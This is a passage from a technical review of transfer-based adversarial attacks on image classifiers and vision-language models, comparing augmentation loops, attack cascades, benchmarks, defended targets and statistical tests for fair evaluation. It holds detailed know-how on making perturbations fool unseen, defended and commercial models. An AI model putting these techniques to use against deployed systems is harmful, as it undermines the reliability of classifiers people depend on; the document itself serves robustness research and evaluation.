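| DI | 28.2 | 4.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 32.9 | 7.3 |
| DI with momentum | 57.1 | 11.8 |

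All four attacks took the same number of gradient evaluations and fooled the surrogate 99.9% of the time. On the ordinary targets, DI alone gained about 16 points over I-FGSM, momentum alone gained 21, and the two together gained 45. With the other three surrogates, the combined gain was within five points of the sum of the separate gains, so the two techniques' gains overlap very little.

They still failed almost nine times in ten on the adversarially trained targets, the kind of model TI was designed to fool. Dong and colleagues report that their best attack fooled eight defended models 82% of the time on average, but their tests used different images and a wider set of defences.

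### Composing dozens of augmentations

Yun, Weingarten and colleagues (2024) tried the same approach in *The Ultimate Combo* with 46 augmentations, the random image changes used when training networks. Their candidates included greyscale, blurring, artificial rain, blanking out rectangles and repainting the image in the style of a Picasso self-portrait. They also included two techniques from earlier attacks: Admix, which blends in a little of another image, and DST, which combines DI, TI and scaling of the pixel values.

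At each step, the attacker makes $m$ altered copies $D_i(x_t)$ of the current image and averages their gradients:

$$\hat g_t = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla_x J(D_i(x_t),\, y)$$

Parallel composition applies each augmentation to separate copies of the image, while serial composition applies each one to the output of the one before, so a single copy might be grey, blurred and rainy. If each of three augmentations makes five copies of each image it receives, parallel composition gives 15 copies and serial composition gives 125.

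With Inception v3 as the surrogate, applying the augmentations in parallel reached 88.9% average transfer, compared with 26.1% for the same augmentations in series. Yun and colleagues suggest that a long series ruins the image. The surrogate labelled 82.4% of clean images correctly after parallel augmentation but only 21.0% after serial augmentation, and a gradient computed on an unrecognisable image is not much help in fooling another model.

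This result isn't evidence against cascades, because serial composition distorts a temporary copy without any limit, whereas a relay cascade changes the attacked image itself and stays within the perturbation budget. A short series of mild augmentations, such as DST, can also work well.

#### Does adding more always help?

Yun and colleagues first tested all $2^7 = 128$ combinations of seven techniques. Adding a technique usually improved transfer or left it unchanged, but sharpening and the Picasso style sometimes reduced it. The best combination used every technique except the Picasso style.

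The seven were the best performers from their categories, though, so this test probably makes adding techniques look safer than it is. In a separate test, DST alone averaged 81.8%. Adding greyscale raised this to 87.0%, but adding CutMix, which pastes in a piece of another image, lowered it to 54.0%.

They then ran a genetic search over all 48 techniques. With a population of 20 and two generations, the search could have tested at most about 60 of the roughly 281 trillion possible combinations. It returned a combination of 33 that includes CutMix, the worst single addition to DST, and leaves out greyscale, the best. The search therefore probably missed the best combination, but its success suggests that many large combinations work about equally well. This may be because the attack averages over 165 copies, so a harmful augmentation that supplies only a few of them has little influence.

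The table compares the results with those of DST and VMI-DST, a version of DST that also adjusts for how much the gradient varies around the image. The success rates are averages over several surrogates, and every attack took ten steps.

| Attack | Gradients per step | Seconds per image | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DST | 5 | 0.72 | 82.1 | 77.4 |
| DST with greyscale | 10 | 1.10 | 86.2 | 83.1 |
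| VMI-DST | 105 | 11.29 | 82.9 | 82.5 |
| Best of the 128 combinations | 30 | 3.62 | 89.6 | 85.3 |
| Combination of 33 | 165 | 40.27 | 92.6 | 91.8 |

The largest combination needs 1,650 gradient evaluations per image, about twice as many as CAA's white-box policy. Most of these evaluations seem unnecessary, because using only 30 of the 165 copies gave roughly the same transfer in 5.54 seconds.

It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from variety. Yun and colleagues report that giving the older attacks more copies made them slower but hardly improved them. However, DST with added random noise, using as many copies as the largest combination, transferred almost as well as the best of the 128 combinations. Noise isn't a varied set of augmentations, so this result suggests that averaging has another benefit.

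That benefit may be a smoother gradient. If the surrogate's gradient is never longer than $I$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the rate at which the averaged gradient changes from place to place is at most

$$\frac{I}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}$$

(The published formula divides by $\sigma^2$, apparently because of a slip in the last integral.) Doubling the noise halves this limit, so small irregularities in the surrogate affect the attack less. The proof covers added noise but not changes such as greyscale or rotation. In the experiments, attacks whose gradients changed less from step to step tended to transfer better.

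Yun and colleagues scored their combinations on the same ImageNet models that they later used as targets, so those targets weren't truly unseen. In their cleaner CIFAR-10 test, against a group of networks trained to resist transfer, the combination of 33 techniques succeeded 80.0% of the time at a perturbation budget of 0.04, compared with 52.6% for the best earlier attack. Its lead was only 0.8 percentage points on a commercial image-labelling service whose model and training data they couldn't see.

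### Fixed and searched combinations on eight targets

*Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Liang, Cao and Xiao, 2026) adds a transformation that imitates a change of viewpoint. The attack, PIA, moves the image's corners by up to 30% of its width or height and stretches the picture to fit. It can move all four corners independently, keep them in a parallelogram or rectangle, or shift the whole image. Each step averages the gradients of 20 transformed copies and adds momentum. A second version, PIA-Mix, randomly applies either PIA or SID to each copy. SID is an earlier method that resizes the image to several scales and blends parts of it.

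They also tested two methods, L2T and OPS, that search for good transformations during the attack. Unlike the searches for CAA and *The Ultimate Combo*, these don't use the targets' outputs.

The tests used 1,000 images, a budget of 16/255 and ten steps. The surrogate was ResNet-50, and the targets were four convolutional and four transformer-based networks. The last two columns come from the published success rates for each target. The number of copies for the two DI-TI combinations is an assumption based on the attacks they extend.

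| Attack | Copies per step | All eight targets | Without the surrogate | Four transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 1 | 49.5 | 42.3 | 19.0 |
| DI | 1 | 60.0 | 54.3 | 27.9 |
| SID | 20 | 82.2 | 79.7 | 65.1 |
| PIA | 20 | 82.9 | 80.5 | 66.4 |
| PIA-Mix | 20 | 85.5 | 83.5 | 71.5 |
| DI-TI-SID | 20 | 85.4 | 83.3 | 71.4 |
| DI-TI-PIA-Mix | 20 | 87.9 | 86.1 | 76.2 |
| L2T | up to 225 | 90.9 | 89.5 | 82.1 |
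| L2T with PIA | up to 225 | 92.1 | 91.0 | 84.5 |
| OPS | 200 | 93.2 | 92.2 | 86.7 |
| OPS with PIA | 200 | 94.2 | 93.3 | 88.5 |

The published averages include ResNet-50, which every attack fooled 100% of the time. Without it, DI's average falls from 60.0% to 54.3% and SID's from 82.2% to 79.7%. SID and every attack below it in the table also fooled each of the other three convolutional networks at least 97.9% of the time, so nearly all the differences among these stronger attacks come from the transformers.

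SID used 200 gradient evaluations per image and DI used ten, so SID's 25-point lead isn't a fair comparison of their transformations. Another experiment by Liang and colleagues suggests that the extra gradients matter a lot. When they restricted PIA to shifting the whole image, it still averaged 69.9% excluding the surrogate, well above DI. TI, which estimates the effect of shifts from a single gradient, averaged 49.0%. TI's shifts are much smaller, however, so the number of gradients may not explain the whole gap.

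The best test of variety kept the number of copies at 20. Excluding the surrogate, PIA alone averaged 80.5%, and mixing it with SID raised this to 83.5%. Adding two more transformations gave 83.1%, so variety helped at first but soon stopped helping. The tests by Yun and colleagues added extra copies with each new augmentation, which may be partly why adding more augmentations nearly always seemed to help.

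Putting DI and TI into the same loop also raised SID from 79.7% to 83.3% and SIA, a weaker attack that shuffles blocks of the image, from 72.6% to 79.4%. As with ILA and the targeted refinements, the weaker attack gained more.

The searched combinations transferred best, but OPS took 2,000 gradient evaluations and 6.3 seconds per image, compared with 200 evaluations and one second for PIA-Mix. Adding PIA to the candidate lists of the two searches gained another 1 to 1.5 points and took almost the same time.

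Extra surrogates may be a better use of computation. When Liang and colleagues ran SID on four convolutional surrogates at once, it fooled the transformers 85.6% of the time with about 800 gradient evaluations. OPS needed 2,000 gradient evaluations to reach 86.7% on one surrogate. PIA-Mix reached 88.1% with all four surrogates, almost the same as OPS with PIA.

### When a third stage reduces transfer

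*On Success and Simplicity* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) reports that adding a stage to a chain can also weaken the attack. The study covers vision-language models, not image classifiers. In most of its tests, a model matches images with captions, and an attack succeeds if the right match drops out of first place or out of the top ten.

Attacks on these models commonly have three stages:

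1. The attacker changes a word in the caption so that it matches the clean image less well.
2. They alter the image so that it matches the changed caption less well.
3. They return to the original caption and change a word again, this time to reduce its match with the altered image.

Ren and colleagues removed the third stage from three published attacks and tested adding it to their own design, SimVLA, which normally omits it. The figures are success rates averaged over three unseen models, both matching directions and both success criteria.

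| Attack | With third stage | Without third stage |
|---|---|---|
| SGA | 30.6 | 33.5 |
| DRA | 32.8 | 33.7 |
| SA-AET | 37.2 | 36.9 |
| SimVLA | 44.2 | 46.8 |

For the three published attacks, removing the stage improved 27 of the 36 individual results. Ren and colleagues write that all three benefit on average, but SA-AET, the strongest of them, got slightly worse. Removing the stage saved only 4% to 6% of the time, so the main reason to drop it is better transfer.

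They blame overfitting. In SGA, the third stage reduced the match between image and caption on the surrogate but made the attack less successful on another model. Running ILA after MI-FGSM had the opposite effect, improving transfer but weakening the attack on the surrogate.

Another possible explanation is that the third stage discards the first stage's caption, so removing the third stage also changes which caption the attacker submits. A caption chosen against the clean image might transfer better than one chosen against an image already fitted to the surrogate. If so, the problem is the third stage itself rather than the number of stages.

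Ren and colleagues also tested the order of the two remaining stages, which Mao and colleagues didn't do directly for CAA. Attacking the image first lowered success from 52.5% to 41.6% when one target model had to find the right caption, but only from 63.7% to 62.4% for another. One stage alters a caption and the other an image, so the result is weak evidence about the best order for two attacks on the same pixels.

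### Loop and chain at equal cost

Suppose an attacker can run 200 gradient evaluations per image. A loop can use them for ten steps with 20 copies each. A chain could take five of those steps, which use 100 evaluations, and run ILA with the other 100.

In the loop, every technique influences every step, and the attacker resolves conflicts between them before changing any pixels. Unlike DASH, which averages finished images, the loop averages gradients and then takes the sign, so a pixel still changes by a full step even when its average gradient is tiny. The loop may also finish sooner, because a graphics card can process 20 copies at once but has to take successive steps in order.

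A chain can use information that doesn't exist until an attack has finished. ILA needs a finished example to define its guide, and a fallback cascade depends on which images the earlier attack failed on. A chain can also switch to a method that doesn't use the surrogate's gradients, such as Square.

An attacker can use both a loop and a chain, since any stage of a chain can itself be a loop. When Huang and colleagues used DI-FGSM as the first stage of ILA, the chain transferred much better than DI-FGSM alone, although the DI-FGSM loop did not include momentum or TI. However, ILPD, a one-stage alternative to ILA, beat a two-stage version.

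Neither result compares a chain with a strong combined loop. Liang and colleagues include no cascade among the attacks they compare. Yun and colleagues tried ILA but left it out of their results because its transfer rates were "uncompetitive", and they give no figures. ILA depends heavily on its first stage, so it might have done better with one of their own combinations as the reference. A fair test would start ILA from such a reference, give the loop and the chain the same 200 gradient evaluations, and test one final image from each on models that were not used to choose either attack.

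## Testing a cascade across models, defences and datasets

A comparison between a chain and a loop can be unfair even when both use the same number of gradient evaluations. The choice of targets, defences and test images can change which attack looks stronger, and so can the way a study averages its results. Recent benchmarks have examined these choices, though mostly for single attacks.

### A hundred attacks under the same conditions

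Wang and colleagues ran their attacks on eight ordinary networks (four convolutional, four transformer) and on five defences. One defence is an adversarially trained network, one adds random noise to the image, and three try to remove the perturbation before classification. The standard surrogate was ResNet-50, one of the eight ordinary networks.

They compare attacks within categories, such as those that transform the image or those that change the loss, and don't combine attacks from different categories. The comparison includes ILA and several related designs, but not CAA or DASH. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 images that each target mislabelled.

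| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 40.6 |
| ILA | 68.7 | 33.4 | 12.8 | 40.0 |
| ILA with a guide from every step | 63.6 | 21.7 | 8.3 | 39.3 |
| MI-FGSM with momentum built up in advance | 72.6 | 49.1 | 18.9 | 40.8 |
| ILPD | 87.4 | 72.2 | 44.6 | 43.8 |
| OPS | 98.8 | 98.7 | 90.6 | 60.9 |

ILA beat MI-FGSM by almost 11 points on VGG-16 but did slightly worse than it on Inception v3 and ViT. Building the guide from every step weakened ILA further, although Li, Guo and Chen had found that this helped. The number of steps may explain much of the disagreement. The benchmark's standard setting is ten iterations, while Li, Guo and Chen ran ILA's second stage for 100. ILPD, which has only one stage, did far better than both versions of ILA, as it had in its developers' own tests.

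OPS had the highest average in the whole benchmark, 91.2%, but it also needs far more computation than MI-FGSM.

Wang and colleagues also found that several attacks do worse than older ones of the same type. VMI-FGSM, which corrects each gradient using gradients from nearby images, averaged 52.7% over all 13 models. Two later attacks, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, averaged 36.3% and 39.9%. Some developers of image transformations had compared their methods with attacks that only adjust the gradient, which are often weaker. Tests of cascades can have the same problem, because a chain of three attacks can easily beat a single attack that was poorly chosen.

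The benchmark's comparisons don't hold computation equal either. VMI-FGSM needs extra gradients at every step, so its lead may not come entirely from a better method. Wang and colleagues recommend that future studies report how much computation attacks use, but their results tables don't include it.

Their averages also include the surrogate. FGSM averaged 30.3% and I-FGSM 27.7%, but without the surrogate, ResNet-50, the averages are 28.7% and 21.7%, which widens the gap from less than three points to seven. The distortion is greater for ensembles, because four of the 13 models are surrogates. A plain ensemble averaged 66.8%, slightly more than the 65.2% for MuMoDIG, which used only ResNet-50 as a surrogate. On the nine models that neither attack used as a surrogate, MuMoDIG averaged 55.3% and the ensemble 52.2%.

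### Equal copies, equal steps or equal time

*Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared five attacks using the same number of altered copies of the image for each, because extra copies usually help an attack. DI, the earliest of the five, did best at one, five and twenty copies. Admix had looked better than DI partly because it used more copies.

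Wang and colleagues' figures fit this explanation. DI averaged 49.6%, Admix 56.6% and DEM 68.1%. DEM averages the gradient over several resized copies of the image, much as a multi-copy DI would.

Comparing attacks by step count can also mislead. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed 164 attacks that work without the target's weights. They argue that an attacker cares about success within the available time and has no reason to stop after a fixed number of steps. To test the difference, they gave attacks 30 minutes per batch of images to make the classifier output a chosen label.

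An attack called SMI-FGSM slightly beat MIDI-FGSM, which combines momentum with DI, when both ran for the same number of steps. But MIDI-FGSM is almost twice as fast, and it did better when both had the same amount of time. MIDI-FGSM's success rate against DenseNet201 rose from under 20% at the usual 40 steps to nearly 80% with enough steps.

Running time also has a drawback, since it depends on the hardware and the code. The number of gradient evaluations is easier to reproduce, so a study of cascades should report both.

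More steps don't always help. Zhao and colleagues found that when any wrong label counts as success, momentum attacks converge within ten steps and continuing can reduce transfer. In their 2023 review, Suya and colleagues similarly found that success against an adversarially trained Inception v3 peaked at around ten steps, while the loss on the surrogates kept rising.

The usual test of a relay cascade compares ten steps of one attack followed by ten of another with twenty steps of the first. If the first attack transfers best after ten steps, running it for twenty makes it a weaker baseline. A fairer test sets a maximum and lets each method use any number of steps up to that. Success on the surrogate reaches 100% almost immediately, so the tester has to choose the number of steps using other models that aren't the final targets.

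Attacks being compared should also have the same access to information. ODS-RGF is a query attack that uses surrogate models, and its developers had shown that it needs fewer queries than Square, which uses none. Suya and colleagues gave Square the same four surrogates by running a transfer attack first. This simple hybrid needed 117 queries on average, compared with 1,242 for ODS-RGF and 2,317 for Square alone, and it succeeded on every image.

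### Defended targets

*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested more than a dozen transfer and query attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 and nine defended networks from RobustBench, a leaderboard that ranks defences by their accuracy under strong white-box attack. The test used 5,000 ImageNet images and a budget of 4/255, a quarter of the budget in Wang and colleagues' benchmark.

One of the strongest attacks was LGV, which trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate, saves 40 versions of the network along the way, and uses each in turn as the surrogate. Djilani and colleagues highlight that its success rate fell from 87.39% to 2.17% against a defence that Salman and colleagues published in 2020.

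Those two figures come from different architectures, an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained ResNet-18. When both targets are ResNet-50s, LGV's success rate falls from 90.11% to either 2.92% or 1.33%, as two of the paper's tables give different figures.

Even with a larger perturbation budget of 16/255, LGV fooled the defended ResNet-50 on about 15% of images, compared with 99.7% for the ordinary one. Running MI-FGSM for five times as many steps raised its success rate on the defended network only from 10.5% to 12.7%.

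#### Errors that existed before the attack

MI-FGSM seems to do much better against adversarial training in the other benchmark, where it scored 40.6% at the same budget of 16/255. However, the two benchmarks use different networks and images, and they define success differently. Djilani and colleagues count an attack as successful if the prediction changes, while Wang and colleagues count every wrong label, including those that were already wrong on the clean image.

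If the network already mislabelled 370 of the 1,000 clean images and stayed wrong on all of them, a success rate of 40.6% would mean that the attack fooled it on only 36 of the other 630, or 5.7%. The benchmark probably included many such errors, because even I-FGSM scored 39.7% on the adversarially trained network. A cascade that scored 43% on that network would look only slightly better than MI-FGSM, even if it had fooled the network on nearly twice as many of the images it originally labelled correctly.

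#### Does accuracy under AutoAttack predict resistance to transfer?

Defences that do better against AutoAttack mostly also do better against attacks without white-box access. AutoAttack succeeded on 50.5% of images against the defended ResNet-18 and on 26.0% against Swin-L, a large transformer trained with heavy data augmentation. Against the same two models, Square succeeded on 20.6% and 8.7% of images respectively, and BASES on 2.4% and 1.3%.

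The relationship is weaker among similar defences. Moving from ResNet-18 to a much larger WideResNet with the same kind of training reduced AutoAttack's success rate by almost eight percentage points, but MI-FGSM's stayed at 1.3%. MI-FGSM's rates are so close to zero that any difference between the two models would be small.

The clearest exception is a defence that mixes the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary one. AutoAttack had its lowest success rate against this defence, 25.5%, yet BASES fooled it 4.8% of the time, more often than it fooled any other defence in the test. Djilani and colleagues suggest that the ordinary surrogates resemble the ordinary half of the mixture. A tester who ranked defences only by AutoAttack would have missed this weakness.

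#### Matching the surrogate to the target

Djilani and colleagues then replaced the ordinary WideResNet-101 surrogate with an adversarially trained one. For BASES, which needs several surrogates, they added a robust Swin-B. Each table cell gives the success rate with ordinary surrogates, then with robust ones. The GHOST attack randomly rescales connections inside the surrogate at each step.

| Attack | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Defended ResNet-18 | Defended Swin-L |
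|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 51.6 → 16.0 | 1.0 → 12.4 | 0.5 → 8.9 |
| GHOST | 49.4 → 18.0 | 1.1 → 14.2 | 0.5 → 8.2 |
| BASES | 81.1 → 17.9 | 2.4 → 12.0 | 1.3 → 12.6 |
| LGV | 87.4 → 81.3 | 2.2 → 2.8 | 1.1 → 1.6 |

Robust surrogates made attacks more effective against robust targets but less effective against the ordinary target. Plain MI-FGSM with a robust surrogate did far better on Swin-L than LGV or BASES with ordinary surrogates, so the choice of surrogate mattered more than the choice of attack. The gradients of robust networks were also closer in direction to each other than to those of ordinary networks, even across very different architectures.

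The earlier hybrid attacks on CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern. This pattern doesn't contradict the study of 68 defended CIFAR-10 models that found no clear link between a surrogate's robustness and its transfer, because that study compared defended models only with each other. For BASES, some of the gain on Swin-L may also come from adding Swin-B, a smaller network with the same kind of architecture and training.

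LGV hardly benefited because its extra training destroyed the surrogate's robustness. Djilani and colleagues attacked ten of the saved networks with AutoAttack, and all ten had a robust accuracy of 0%. The networks that GHOST produced from the same surrogate averaged 51.5%. An early stage can therefore remove a property that a later stage needs, and the tester may not notice without checking the surrogate between stages.

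#### One defence isn't enough

Which attack works best can depend on the defence. In Wang and colleagues' results, DI fooled ViT 27.5% of the time and TI 15.3%. Against DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model to clean the image, TI succeeded 32.3% of the time and DI 19.9%. Zhao and colleagues report that DiffPure is vulnerable to some transfer attacks despite claims of high white-box robustness. In the 2026 benchmark, OPS fooled DiffPure on 88.9% of images and I-FGSM on 8.7%.

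A cascade tested only against DiffPure could look excellent because one stage happens to survive cleaning. Surviving such changes to the image is useful, as it was for DASH, but testers should report it separately from success on an unseen network.

### When the training data differ

An adversarial image may fail to transfer because the target has a different architecture or because it was trained on different data. Most tests can't distinguish these causes, since the surrogate and target usually share a training set such as CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. CAA's policies worked on other datasets, but only with white-box access to each new network.

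Suya and colleagues sort attackers by whether their data overlap with the target's completely, partly or not at all. The overlap can be in the images, the labels or both. Most transfer attacks in their review assume complete overlap. Attacks with partial overlap do better than those with none. None of the reviewed transfer attacks used a large set of images from a different source, though attackers are likely to face that situation. Someone testing a private medical classifier, for instance, might have all of ImageNet but no medical scans.

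A controlled test would keep the architecture fixed and change only the data. A tester could divide CIFAR-100 into two groups of 50 classes, split the images of the first group into halves A and B, and train the surrogate on half A. The targets would then be:

| Target's training data | Shared with the surrogate |
|---|---|
| Half A, different random start | Images and classes |
| Half B | Classes only |
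| The other 50 classes | Neither |

The first target is needed as a control because Levy and colleagues found that transfer can be poor even between two networks with the same architecture and training data. If a cascade succeeded on 40% of images against the first target and 34% against the second, the change of training images would account for the difference of six percentage points.

Changing the classes also rules out the usual loss $J(x, y)$, which needs the surrogate's score for the correct label $y$. A surrogate trained on other classes has no such score. The attacker can instead try to move the image's features away from their original values, and Suya and colleagues note that attacks in this setting rely on specially designed losses. ILA's projection loss doesn't use labels, so the second stage could run unchanged, but the first would still need a loss that works without $y$. The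 first stage is therefore more likely to fail when the classes change.

Some attacks do transfer between kinds of image. CDTP trains a generator on images such as paintings or cartoons, then uses it to perturb photographs. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the perturbed photographs fooled VGG-16 99.2% of the time, Inception v3 95.9% and ViT 38.3%. These results don't measure transfer between training sets, because the generator is trained to fool an existing classifier, which may have been trained on the same photographs as the target.

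Jalwana and colleagues' results suggest that a cascade's lead on ImageNet networks is weak evidence that it will also lead on a target whose training data is unknown. Yun and colleagues' largest combination lost nearly all of its lead on a commercial service, but the service differed from the other targets in many ways, so training data may not be the reason.

### What 1,000 images can show

Many transfer studies, including Wang and colleagues' benchmark, use the same 1,000 images, known as the ImageNet-compatible set. It includes correct labels, and target labels for targeted attacks, which makes results easier to compare. But ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the set has only about one image per class and can't show whether an attack works on dogs but fails on vehicles.

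Developers who keep adjusting their attacks on the same images may also overfit to those images. Studies that keep only the images every model labels correctly remove errors that existed before the attack, but they also remove the harder photographs, and adding a weak model can change which images remain. The photographs in this set also come from one kind of source, however many architectures a study tests on them.

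Even a perfectly representative sample of 1,000 leaves considerable sampling error. If an attack succeeds on a share $p$ of $n$ images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At $p = 0.5$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, or about 3.1 points either way. With 5,000 images, as in the tests by Zhao and colleagues and by Djilani and colleagues, the margin is 1.4 points.

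Repeating an attack with different random seeds doesn't measure this error. Djilani and colleagues report that MI-FGSM's success rate on the ordinary ResNet-50 was 51.62% ± 0.0 over three seeds. The attack has no random element, so it always gives the same result on the same images. A new sample of 5,000 photographs could easily give 50.5% or 52.5%.

#### Comparing two attacks on the same images

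If two studies each used their own 1,000 images, the margin of error on the difference between two attacks with success rates near 50% would be about 4.4 percentage points. Most gains from cascading are smaller than that. But when both attacks run on the same images, the tester can compare them image by image, and only the images where one attack succeeds and the other fails affect the comparison.

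Suppose a cascade fools the target on 520 of 1,000 images and a single attack fools it on 500:

| | Single attack succeeds | Single attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade succeeds | 480 | 40 |
| Cascade fails | 20 | 460 |

Only 60 images distinguish the two attacks, and the cascade wins 40 of them. If the attacks were equally good, each of the 60 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur a little over 1% of the time. This is McNemar's test. With $b$ images broken only by the cascade and $c$ only by the single attack, the standard error of the difference is

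$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Here it is 0.77 points, so the two-point gain has a margin of about 1.5 points instead of 4.4.

The improvement from pairing depends on the two attacks agreeing on most images. If only the cascade broke 270 images and only the single attack broke another 250, the gain would still be two points, but the margin of error would be 4.5 points. A relay cascade shares much of its computation with its first stage, so the two will often agree, and a paired test should suit it well. Even so, detecting a gain of half a point with 6% disagreement would take more than 9,000 images.

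Studies rarely publish the four counts in such a table, and readers cannot work them out from the two success rates. If studies listed the images on which each attack fooled the classifier, others could run the test later.

#### Few models, and many attempts

A paired test accounts for uncertainty from the choice of images, but not from the choice of models. For example, CAA's average lead of 0.25 points over an ensemble came from only six surrogate-target pairs. Treating the pairs as independent gives a margin of error of about 0.29 points, so the true lead could be zero. The margin is probably wider, because the six pairs come from three networks.

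Picking the best of many tested attacks also tends to overstate how good it is. If a hundred equally good attacks had independent errors with a standard error of 1.6 points, the best of them would appear about four points better than it was. The bias is smaller when all the attacks are tested on the same images, but the winner of a large benchmark still needs a second test on new images.

### A fair test of a cascade

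Consider a cascade with three stages: A is MI-FGSM with DI, B is PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss, and C is ILA. The attacker can use up to 200 gradient evaluations per image. A useful test would include at least these runs:

| Run | Gradient evaluations | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A → B → C | 50 + 50 + 100 | The full cascade |
| B → A → C, A → C → B, B → C → A | 200 each | Effect of order |
| A → C | 50 + 100 | What B adds, including its extra steps |
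| A → C | 100 + 100 | Whether B uses those steps better than A would |
| A, B and the best single loop, each alone | Up to 200 each | Whether chaining helps at all |
| A on four surrogates, 50 steps | 200 | Whether extra surrogates are a better use of computation |

The tester would repeat both shortened runs, once with A removed and once with C removed. Both are needed because removing a stage also removes computation. If the cascade beats the 150-evaluation version but not the 200-evaluation one, B contributed only extra steps. Only four of the six orders are possible, because C can't go first: ILA needs a finished example.

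Every stage must stay within the same distance of the clean image, which CAA's re-projection would ensure. Zhao and colleagues found that attacks with the same pixel limit still differ greatly on other measures of visibility, and that all 23 transfer attacks they tested were more visible than PGD. The tester should therefore also record the average change and a similarity measure such as SSIM. If the cascade does better only because it uses more of the allowed change, a single attack with larger steps might do as well.

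#### Counting preparation

Search and training also belong in the total. If preparation takes $S$ gradient evaluations and the attacker then uses $g$ on each of $n$ images, the real cost per image is

$$g + \frac{S}{n}$$

Djilani and colleagues list ten model calls per image for MI-FGSM, 60 for VMI-FGSM, 150 for Admix and about 2,000 for BASES. They also list ten for LGV, but that count excludes its preparation, which takes five passes through the training data. If that means all of ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images, LGV needs about 6.4 million gradient computations before the attack starts. Spread over 5,000 test images, that adds about 1,280 per image.

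A tester who will reuse the prepared surrogate, or a policy found by search, for years can reasonably divide $S$ by a larger $n$. But the study should report $S$ separately so that readers can do the division for their own use.

#### Keeping the targets out of the design

The models need to be split into surrogates, development models and targets. The attacker computes gradients on the surrogates and uses the development models to make every design choice, including the order of the stages, ILA's layer, the number of steps and when to stop. The attacker sends images to the targets only once the design is final. A real attacker can own development models, so using them doesn't break the assumption that the target is hidden.

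The networks in one group should not closely resemble those in the other. DASH's results showed how well images transfer between two networks of the same design, and a robust Swin-B may be an unusually good stand-in for a robust Swin-L. It would be safer to keep whole families of architectures and training methods out of the development group. The targets should include ordinary and defended networks, and at least one trained on different data. Success rates on the targets should not be close to 0% or 100%, because two attacks that both succeed 99% of the time on VGG-16, or 1% of the time on Swin-L, are almost impossible to tell apart.

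A model name can refer to more than one network. Wang and colleagues warn that torchvision, a widely used software library, has released new ResNet weights that are more robust than the old ones. If a study reports only "ResNet-50", readers can't tell which version it attacked.

#### Submitting one image

Each method should produce one final image per test photograph, which the tester submits once. Pooling the outputs of several stages would give the cascade more attempts than the other methods. A fallback cascade that checks the target between stages should be compared separately, with query attacks that use the same number of queries.

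Wang and colleagues also recommend saving the images in an ordinary format before testing them, because some studies use decimal pixel values that ordinary image files don't store. If an attack raises a pixel from 100 to 100.4, saving the image as a PNG rounds it back to 100. JPEG compression can alter pixels further and may push some beyond the budget, so the tester should check the saved file against the budget.

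The tester can use the development models to choose one of the four orders. Only that version should then be compared with the best single attack and the best ensemble on the targets, using the paired test. Trying every order on the targets and reporting the best one would make the targets part of the search.
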